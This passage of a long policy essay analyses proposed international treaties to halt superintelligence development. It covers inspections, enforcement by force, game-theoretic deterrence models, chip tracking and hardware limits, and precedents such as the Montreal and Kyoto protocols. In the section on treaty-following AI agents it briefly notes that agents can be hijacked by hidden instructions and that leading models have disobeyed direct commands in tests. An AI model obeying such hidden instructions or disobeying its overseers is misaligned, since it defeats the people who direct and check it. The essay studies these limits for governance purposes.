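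The same rule applies to challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where someone suspects secret work. Once the council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, which would make it hard to remove chips, though not to delete files. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

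The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned, unfiltered, so neither would depend on the council for information. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The draft's term for forceful enforcement is "protective actions". Members are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless there is no time. After that they can sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means. Any member with credible evidence can take these steps without the council's permission. The same measures apply to states that never join.

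The draft also limits this power. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it may not annex territory, change the regime or pursue other military aims. It must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. In return, the other members promise not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards.

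A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. It can still face protective actions after it leaves. These rules are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a country determined to race would have little reason to dismantle its data centers before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards the parties could add, similar to Plan A's chip codes and foreign data centers.

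### Whether the draft has an outside enforcer

Most countries would be subject to outside enforcement. If a mid-sized state built a secret cluster of AI chips, two governments it did not control would decide whether it had broken the rules. They could call for sanctions or, if the chips had the right mechanism built in, disable them remotely. If these measures failed, the state would face the two governments' much stronger militaries.

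The United States and China would have to enforce the treaty against each other, because each could block an inspection on its own territory and a finding against itself. If one did so, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and decide for itself whether to attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. In a dispute between these two countries, their treaty would therefore be close to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. It would add a complaints procedure and a promise not to strike back, but nobody could make a nuclear power keep that promise after an attack on its data centers.

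A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes closer to outside enforcement. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Most of its articles are nearly identical to its companion's, but its council has 15 members, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten others elected by the treaty's members. A simple majority can order an inspection or find a violation, so no great power has a veto. Baruch also proposed removing the veto, and Gromyko's objection to his plan would apply here too. China would worry about being outvoted, since the United States, Britain and France hold three of the permanent seats.

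| Proposal | Who declares a breach | Can an accused great power block that? | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | an authority that decides by majority | no | left open; in practice, states |
| Yudkowsky (2023) | allied governments, from their own intelligence | no | the same governments |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | a council of 15, by majority | no | any member |
| Scher and colleagues | the United States and China together | yes, if it sits on the council | any member |

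None of these enforcers would be neutral. If a superintelligence anywhere endangers everyone, every state is an injured party. Scher and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they justify force as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, though many lawyers would dispute that the article covers a training run, because it refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. A more practical test than neutrality is whether anyone can act against a state without its consent and with enough strength to succeed. The two-member council meets this test for weak states but not for the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

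### How large a penalty has to be

An outside enforcer has one advantage that does not depend on neutrality: it can choose the size of the penalty. Let F be the loss that the penalty inflicts and p the probability that the enforcer catches a violator and imposes it. A state that cheats can then expect T − pF. It will comply if this is no more than C, which means that

F ≥ (T − C) / p.

With the payoffs from Gan, T − C is 0.7, so F must be at least 1.4 if the enforcer punishes half of all breaches and at least 2.8 if it punishes a quarter of them. These figures are only illustrative.

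A rival that resumes the race imposes a fixed loss of T − R, or 2.2, which is enough to deter a violation if p is at least 32 percent. If p is 50 percent, an outside enforcer therefore adds nothing. Below 32 percent, it could raise the penalty, but only to a loss of 3.2, which would leave the violator with nothing. Even that would deter a violation only if p were at least 22 percent. Below 22 percent, the enforcer would do better to improve its inspections than to threaten a larger penalty.

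The freedom to choose F is more valuable when a race would be a mild punishment. If R were 2.0 instead of 1.0, a violator would lose only 1.2 if the race resumed, and p would have to be at least 58 percent to deter a violation. With an enforcer able to impose a loss of 3.2, p would still have to be only 22 percent. The higher R fits a government that thinks it would do well in a race and so has little to fear from starting one.

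Penalties could also fall on individuals. Baruch suggested applying the principles of the Nuremberg trials to people who broke the atomic rules, and Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A leader might fear a trial more than damage to the national economy. But a court would need the leader in custody, which is unlikely if the leader's country has just won a decisive advantage.

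Any penalty, including sanctions and airstrikes, may stop hurting a violator once it controls a superintelligence, so F could fall to almost nothing. Therefore, p is the probability that the enforcer stops a breach in time. If inspectors detect 80 percent of violations and the enforcer acts soon enough in half of those cases, p is 0.4 and F must be at least 1.75.

A stronger enforcer could punish a secret AI project more severely, but it would still have to find the project, which may be difficult. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from August 2025, Scher described small data centers and the ban on research as hard to verify. He worried that the United States and China might each hide some chips before inspectors arrived and recruit top scientists for a secret project.

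### The danger of an enforcer that is strong enough

An enforcer able to hurt a great power for cheating could also hurt it for other reasons. Suppose a state gets a payoff of C from complying with the agreement, but expects the enforcer to punish it anyway with probability a, at a loss of F. Its expected payoff is then C − aF, and it will join only if this is more than R, its payoff from a race. If F is 3.2, Gan's payoffs imply that the state would join if it put the risk of unjust punishment below 47 percent. If R were 2.0, it would join only if it put the risk below 16 percent. The Soviet Union in 1946 resembled the second case, since it expected to have its own bomb before long and so had less to lose by refusing.

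Unjustly punishing compliant states also weakens deterrence, because a state gains less by complying. The required penalty, F, rises to (T − C)/(p − a). If p is 0.5 and a is 0.1, F must be at least 1.75 instead of 1.4. If the enforcer raises its penalties to compensate, the states it wants to recruit will fear it more.

The MIRI draft gives its council considerable power over everyone else. The United States and China could amend the whole agreement between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The two countries could also tighten limits on foreign chips or research in ways that protected their own companies. The limits on protective actions would offer some defense against abuse, but the council reviews those actions by consensus, so if the United States bombed a data center on a pretext, it could veto any finding of wrongdoing.

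Governments may prefer not to create such a body. The Spectator observed in 1946 that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to the authority Baruch proposed. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky later argued, according to a critic in a United Nations debate, that international control was essential but sovereignty must remain inviolate. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure of Baruch's plan as a sign that countries strongly resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

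Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt, they argue, would give societies time to build institutions that could handle it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and carry out extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared control would reduce the risk of misuse.

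This is a good answer to someone who would otherwise let the race continue, but a weaker one to someone who prefers a deal like Plan A, which also slows the race but does not put two governments in charge of all the others. It also addresses what governments might do to their own citizens more fully than what the council might do to other countries.

Scher and colleagues concede that states lack the political will for their treaty. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk, and they suggest starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. But leaders who were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would be in an assurance game and would need an enforcer much less. Scher and colleagues want force available against leaders who remain unconvinced and still see superintelligence as a prize. A coalition of frightened states could probably stop such a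 leader in a small country. If the unconvinced leader governed the United States or China, the coalition would have lost half of its council and would be facing a nuclear power. The military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, from the bombing of Iraq in 1998 to the strikes on Iran in 2025, all involved countries without nuclear weapons.

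## Can a response come in time?

A penalty deters a breakout only if it arrives before the violator's lead is secure, whether a rival or a council of states imposes it. Gan works out how much time there would be to respond during a pause, how good monitoring would have to be for a response to come in that time, and whether two countries would pay for monitoring that good. In the main example, they are no longer willing to pay after about 19 months, even if neither has cheated.

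The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. For 36 months, both are supposed to stop making their AI systems more capable while continuing their safety research. At a review date, the leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to keep to the pause or advance in secret. If monitoring exposes a secret advance early enough, the other country restarts its development and the two race.

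### The chance of a timely finding

A state that cheats on a partner who complies gets R if monitoring exposes it within the response window and T otherwise. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of exposure in time is at least (T − C)/(T − R), or 32 percent, the same threshold that applied to a rival's threat to resume the race. A government that weighed its chances this way would comply even if two out of three breakouts went unnoticed until too late. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it overestimated its secrecy, would succeed about two times out of three. That risk would be unacceptable to anyone who thinks, like the MIRI researchers, that even one superintelligence must not be built.

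Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one in a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. For a 12-month window, that requires an m of 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. A 6-month window requires findings twice as often.

### What the two countries will pay

In the example, monitoring that produces m findings per month costs each country 27m. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race (C − R), so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Deterrence needs m to be at least 0.383/w. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With less time than that, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth.

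The spending limit also restricts how safe the agreement can be. At the start of the pause, with a 12-month window, the most intense monitoring the two countries would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of a timely finding. To raise that to 90 percent, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times its total gain from cooperating.

### Why the window shrinks

In the model, the follower's breakout succeeds when its secret program reaches the level at which the leader stopped. A breakout that begins at the start of the pause takes 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader's methods. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, and the follower has to make the remaining progress through its own, slower research.

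Neither country's best model improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret program that begins later starts with the same level of model but more compute, so it catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff left after that cost (a race gives 1.0) |
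|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Better monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. An inspector watching only the gap between the two countries' models would see no change. A verification standard can also go out of date. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret program, they would find one that began on the first day of the pause in time, but not one that began a year into the pause.

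The end date moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

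With monitoring at half the cost, the pause is nearly safe to its end. A breakout that began after month 31.8 could not catch up with the leader before the leader's scheduled restart at month 36.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, if the follower does as much safety work as the leader, the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window drops to 5.4 months. Inspectors would have to check that the safety research was real, which is harder than counting chips. If these checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent, the benefit disappears. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes safety tests, evaluation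 results and the amount of compute among the claims that verification could cover.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because its own research would not slow down as the gap closed. Since 4.4 months is shorter than the critical window, the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, and the agreement could then start.

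If the two countries also have equally capable models, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether an agreement holds, and for how long, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan measures the lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement holds. If the lead must be 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it must be 18 months, until month 22.8.

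This complicates the argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. A close race may make both governments more willing to sign, but it gives each less time to respond to the other. Plan A has the same difficulty, since it attracts China by letting it catch up. Publishing training methods, as Plan A requires, would make cheating easier to notice but also let a follower learn faster. If the follower learned from the leader half as fast, the initial window would grow from 12 months to about 15.

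Unequal prospects in a race do not necessarily help sustain an agreement. If the leader expected to end up with 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the agreement would end at month 10.8.

### When restarting is too dangerous

The payoff table puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent. Under the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes the pace of development, the chance would be 80 percent for a race that began at the start of the pause. R would then be 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. A country that kept waiting could not do worse than −0.2, however dangerous its rival's project was, because pausing lowers its payoff by only 0.2. It would therefore rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible, and better monitoring would only give it earlier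 notice of a violation it was not going to answer.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then holds until month 10.4. Something else would have to protect it in the first six months, and fear of the technology might be enough. In this version the pause itself carries a 2.3 percent risk, so T exceeds C only if a lone advance is less than about 29 percent likely to end in catastrophe.

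Lower danger does not solve the problem, because it leaves less to gain from a pause. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the two countries will pay for hardly any monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### What the dates depend on

Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than measuring them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race by mistake, and treats each review date separately. Two governments that both expected their agreement to fail at month 19 might start preparing for a race at month 12, though the hope of renewing it could also make them more careful.

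The assumption that a temporary lead is decisive matters even more. Suppose the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months. The follower would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed and once it is ahead it has nobody to learn from. The follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to cripple the leader's data centers. If all that mattered was arriving first, the follower's catch-up time would not set a deadline.

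The window shrinks because compute grows, and compute may grow more slowly than the model assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that growth would soon slow, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want returns before they spend more. For two equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula puts the end of the agreement at month 12.4 if compute doubles twice a year and at about month 22 if it doubles once a year. If the parties stopped adding chips, as Tom Davidson suggests, the window would not shrink at all.

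In the model, a secret program also benefits from all of this growth, but a real one might not. New chips would go into monitored data centers, where inspectors could discover a forbidden training run quickly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test, based on a site's power use, that catches most disguised runs within a day, far faster than one finding every 31 months. A cheat could use chips unknown to inspectors, but this hidden stock would not grow if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. The window for a hidden project would then stay roughly the same length throughout the pause.

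The danger from hidden chips therefore depends mostly on how many there are when the agreement begins. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider it feasible to track new chips, since very few companies can make them, but find that locating existing ones is the weakest part of verification. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, 4.5 million have not been traced to a company. They could fill hundreds of sites too small for satellites to find reliably, although many of the owners are probably ordinary businesses. If dangerous models come to need less compute, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become impossible before the other parts of verification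 do.

### An enforcer that has to deliberate

In Gan's model, the victim of a breach responds directly. The model doesn't include an outside enforcer, but the same arithmetic applies if the enforcer's action hurts the cheater as much as a race would. If a council took two months to hear the case and act, the agreement would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If it took more than about five months, the agreement could not start, because less than the critical 6.89 months would remain of the initial 12.

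The MIRI draft treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself. If the council then decided at once, the agreement would last about a month less because of the delay. Councils often take much longer, and a veto can make the delay permanent. After an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, the UN Security Council took until December 2006 to impose its first sanctions on Iran.

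An outside enforcer can make up for some delay by imposing a harsher penalty. If it could leave the violator with nothing, a 22 percent chance of a timely finding would be enough, and the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months. The enforcer could then take nearly two and a half months longer to act than a victim that restarts immediately, and the agreement would last just as long.

The MIRI draft avoids the delay by letting members act before the council has judged the case, but members can then use force without the independent judgment that a council is supposed to provide first.

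### Inspections that expose secrets

At the start of the pause, monitoring in Gan's example costs each country 0.86, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing the AI. That is implausibly high if it covers only inspectors and cameras. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the money spent on monitoring is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and that governments refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors might see.

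In their model, an agreement is workable only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no deal. If monitoring revealed no secrets, a deal would always be possible, even where one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slow side would learn of a breach immediately, so it would be no worse off than without an agreement.

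This result is much more hopeful than Gan's because of how the cost of monitoring is treated. If monitoring is free, the critical window shrinks to nothing and the agreement does not run out of time. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the security risk. In a realistic model, inspectors would probably need only a small budget, but inspections would expose many secrets, and neither government could reduce that exposure by spending more.

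Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To prove it had given up its weapons programs, Iraq would have had to let inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and into the office that both concealed the weapons and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after suspending the programs, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

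Under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, rivals had plenty of time to respond without sending inspectors, because spies could see a battleship under construction and it took years to finish. The same governments failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and Britain opposed the inspections that a limit would have required, partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. Like an aircraft factory, a data center can switch uses quickly, from serving customers to training a new model. But AI also resembles battleships, because it needs a few very large and conspicuous sites, at least for now.

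Better instruments can reduce how much an inspection reveals. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A power meter outside a data center could similarly indicate that a training run is under way without giving the inspector access to the model.

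Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third-party monitor that sees everything but reports only whether the state is complying. An outside body might therefore be more useful for detecting a breach than for punishing one. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, though, and the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to spy.

### Limits built into chips

A limit built into AI chips could stop a forbidden training run before anyone had to discover it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines a tamper-resistant processor that would sit alongside each AI chip. In one version, the processor only reports what the chip has been doing, in a form that other governments can check without seeing the rest of the owner's work. In a stricter version, it blocks prohibited computations. These stricter chips would accept new rules only if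 all the major parties had signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules would expire after a few months, and a chip without an update would then lock.

Under the strict version, no government could abandon the limits overnight. It would have to tamper with its chips or manufacture new ones, which would give its rivals time to notice. But the rivals' chips would be locked too. If a country found a software flaw that freed its own chips, its rivals might need weeks or months to free theirs, and that kind of delay shortens Gan's agreement. The cheating country could also refuse to sign the next update, so that everyone else's chips locked. Letting a majority of the parties extend the existing rules would prevent that lockout, but rivals would still need time to free their chips from the limits. For these reasons, the paper predicts that the version that only reports would be more stable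 in most cases.

Its argument rests on a simple condition. Let W be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the agreement holds when W(1 − D)q is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and D at 10 percent, q has to be below 74 percent. Quick detection keeps q close to 50 percent, well below that limit. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, q has to be below 56 percent, and even a short head start could push it past the limit.

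According to the paper, it is currently implausible that a country could gain a decisive lead within hours, before the others could respond. That may change if compute accumulates as it does under Plan A.

The parties would also have to trust the chips. The paper proposes that they inspect factories together and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Millions of chips already in use have no such processor, and the parties would have to register or retire them.

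### AI agents that obey a treaty

To the extent that AI agents do the research that makes AI more capable, they could refuse to do research that violates an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use agents which follow instructions loyally except when an action would violate a designated treaty. Such a treaty could limit AI research that agents carry out too fast for people to control. The agents would refuse a government's order to break the limit, so the agreement would not depend on later punishment. The paper argues that inspections could also be less intrusive.

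It acknowledges that the technology may not be ready. Attackers can hijack agents with hidden instructions, and in tests, leading models have sometimes disobeyed direct commands. Other governments would also need proof that a country's agents really were obedient, but a secret project would use a copy trained without the refusals. Inspectors would have to look for that copy, which might run on hidden chips.

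Treaty-following agents might therefore slow a cheat down without stopping it. That would still help, since in Gan's model cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent lengthens the initial window from 12 months to 13.5.

### What could be measured

Governments could measure several of the quantities that Gan had to assume. The most useful one to measure would be how quickly inspectors find a hidden data center. A cooperating country could hide clusters of different sizes and let a team with realistic powers search for them. In the main example, inspectors have to make a finding every 31 months on average at the start of the pause and every 15 months by its second anniversary. If they could find sites below 10 megawatts much faster than that, the shrinking window would be a smaller problem.

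Limits on research need similar trials. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including methods for exposing secret projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

Catch-up time can already be partly observed. Researchers could compare how long companies take to match a leading model when its methods are public and when they are secret, which would show how much a follower depends on learning from the leader. The halts in training at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 are a small natural experiment, if anyone can establish how far their rivals caught up.

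Exercises could also show how long a government needs to decide to act after the first evidence of a breach. This delay deserves more attention than it gets, since each month of it shortens the agreement by about four months in the main example. Trial inspections at a few data centers would show which secrets the two countries' security services were unwilling to expose, and so give a better idea of the drawbacks of monitoring.

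The size of a decisive lead determines whether an agreement between equal rivals never starts or lasts almost two years. No trial can establish that size, so governments will have to judge for themselves what a more capable AI system would let a rival do.

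## Which states must take part, and what keeps them in?

The number of states an AI agreement needs depends on how their restraint combines. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) is about benefits that reach every country, whether or not it helped to provide them. It separates benefits that depend on the combined efforts of all states from those that depend on the state that does least. Emission cuts are a combined effort because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a treaty that covers half the world's emissions can still do about half the good. Eradicating a disease depends on the state that does least. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, it threatened all the others, however many people they had vaccinated.

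Restraint on AI resembles disease eradication if one reckless project can harm everyone, and the resemblance is closer the more dangerous each project would be. Suppose five countries could build a superintelligence and each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If all five try, the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent. If four hold back, it falls to 20 percent, so a treaty that leaves out one country still removes most of the danger. But if each attempt is 90 percent likely to end in catastrophe, persuading four of the five to stop only lowers the risk from near certainty to 90 percent. Anyone who thinks a single project would probably be fatal therefore has to insist on covering every capable state, while someone less worried can accept gaps.

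The last holdout's motives are different, though. A country that still had smallpox wanted to get rid of it, and the main obstacle was money. According to The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*, Barrett pointed out that the last country to eliminate a disease eradicates it for the whole world but considers only its own benefit. Other countries therefore had to help, and the smallpox campaign struggled for money and nearly failed, even though its benefits were more than 400 times its costs. By contrast, the last country developing AI would have a stronger reason to continue than it had while its rivals were racing. Under Gan's payoffs, a state gains 0.4 by advancing if the other side is advancing too, and 0.7 if the other side has stopped.

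### The fur seal treaty

By 1900, hunters had killed most of the fur seals of the North Pacific. The seals breed on a few islands, which by 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan, but they spend much of the year in the open sea, where anyone could shoot them. Canadian and Japanese crews killed nursing mothers there along with the males, and lost many animals that sank. On the islands, hunters could take only surplus young males, so each skin taken there did much less harm to the herd than one taken at sea. All the countries involved could therefore gain if the killing moved ashore.

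In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) agreed to ban the hunting of fur seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15 percent of the skins they took on their islands, and Japan shared the catch from its own smaller herd. The four also refused to import skins that anyone had taken at sea. This left other countries little reason to send out ships, since they could no longer sell skins in London, the center of the trade. Barrett (2003) covers the treaty in a chapter titled *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation*.

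The shares also let each side punish the other without losing much itself. They fell due every year, so Canada would lose its share as soon as its crews went back to sea, and the United States would have more skins to sell if it withheld that share. If the skins stopped arriving, Canada and Japan could send their crews out again. The herds recovered, and the treaty lasted until Japan gave notice in 1940.

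### The Montreal Protocol

A bargain among four governments could not have protected the ozone layer, because far too many countries made or used the chemicals that destroy it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases those chemicals out, brings countries in by banning members from trading the chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers this ban the main incentive to join and comply. The threat of the ban was enough that members never had to impose it.

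Trade bans often make poor threats because they also hurt the countries that impose them. In Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible because members would have been worse off without it. If they had only cut back on the chemicals, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage, and those countries could have sold the same refrigerants back to them. Enforcing the ban would therefore protect a member's own industry as well as the ozone layer.

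The threat also grows as more states join, as a variation on the earlier hundred-state example shows. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and brings every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, so signing leaves it 2.5 worse off, other things being equal. In this variation, members and non-members can no longer trade with each other, and each state loses 0.05 for every state it can no longer trade with.

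| Other states that have signed | Loss from signing | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.95 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4.95 | 2.50 |
| 75 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| 90 | 2.95 | 4.50 |
| 99 | 2.50 | 4.95 |

Signing becomes the better choice once 75 others have signed, so it is stable for no country to join and also for every country to join, as in an assurance game. *Earth stewardship* describes the same kind of shift, from a prisoners' dilemma to a coordination problem, and offers the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries can solve it.

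Early signers still lose out if too few others follow. A minimum participation clause removes this risk by keeping the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. In the example, a threshold of 76 states would mean that no state lost by signing early.

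Poorer countries got looser limits at first but eventually had to meet the same limits as rich ones. Since 1990, a fund financed by rich countries has covered the poorer countries' compliance costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Barrett warns against expecting the same success elsewhere, because he considers the starting conditions "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made them were also in the best position to make the substitutes, and the treaty created a market for the substitutes as it closed the old one.

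### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had many members, but very few of them had to change what they were doing. It required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, partly because it feared industry would move to countries without limits. China, India and other developing countries joined but were not required to cut their emissions. Russia joined with a limit well above its actual emissions.

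Kyoto also had a minimum participation clause. It could take effect only when 55 countries had ratified, including industrial countries that had produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the other large emitters knew that the treaty needed most of them. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests, and the treaty had to wait for Russia, which ratified in 2004. Such a clause stops a state from free riding on a small group, but it also lets any essential state demand concessions. An AI treaty that required every capable state to join would give each of them that power.

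The penalty for violators was weaker still. A country that emitted 100 tons too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next, a 30 percent penalty. But nobody else imposed this penalty, and the violator had to consent to its own limit for the next period, so it could hold out for a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss that target and carry the required cuts forward. The rule was not legally binding either. In 2005, Canada's emissions were 30 percent above its target. In 2011, three years after Barrett's article, Canada announced that it was leaving.

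Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large changes in their behavior, and that fixing one of these problems usually makes another worse. Tougher penalties, for example, give negotiators a reason to weaken the limits so that no country will be penalized. The European Union has repeatedly tried to avoid this tradeoff by making conditional offers. In 1992 it proposed an energy tax if other rich countries adopted one too, and before Kyoto it offered a 15 percent cut on similar terms. The others refused both times. Proposals for the United States to slow AI development if China does the same are also conditional offers, and they will work only if China would rather have both countries slow down than go on alone.

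### A coalition that controls the chips

The technical governance team at MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside its proposed treaty could undo everyone else's caution. The team argues that a coalition could still succeed without every country joining if its members controlled the supply of AI chips, because a country without enough chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

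Few companies can make these chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all of those designs. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips use. The coalition would deny outsiders the chips and the equipment to make them. Since chips wear out and become obsolete, an outsider's existing stock would gradually lose its value.

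Members would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. They would forbid their citizens from helping with dangerous research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and giving poorer members technical help. The United States and China would do most of the early monitoring, so that small countries would not have to pay for it.

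Some of this resembles the Montreal design. An import ban would protect members' AI companies from foreign competitors that spent nothing on safety, giving those companies a reason to support it. Denying chips to outsiders would do more than Montreal's trade ban could, because it would take away their means to do harm as well as penalize them. But members' chipmakers would lose customers. AI also has no equivalent of the cheap substitutes that won over the chemical industry. A company stopped by a capability limit can keep selling its existing models, but it cannot sell a harmless version of the one it wanted to build.

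MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek forbidden weapons. North Korea is an awkward precedent because it built its bombs despite severe sanctions. Although the Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive one such failure, a treaty against a technology that could kill everyone might not.

The argument also depends on China being a member. MIRI considers it virtually impossible for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art chips if the coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies. That is a good reason to think a treaty could work without a country such as Brazil, but whether it could work without China depends on which chips China can make for itself.

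### China's own chips

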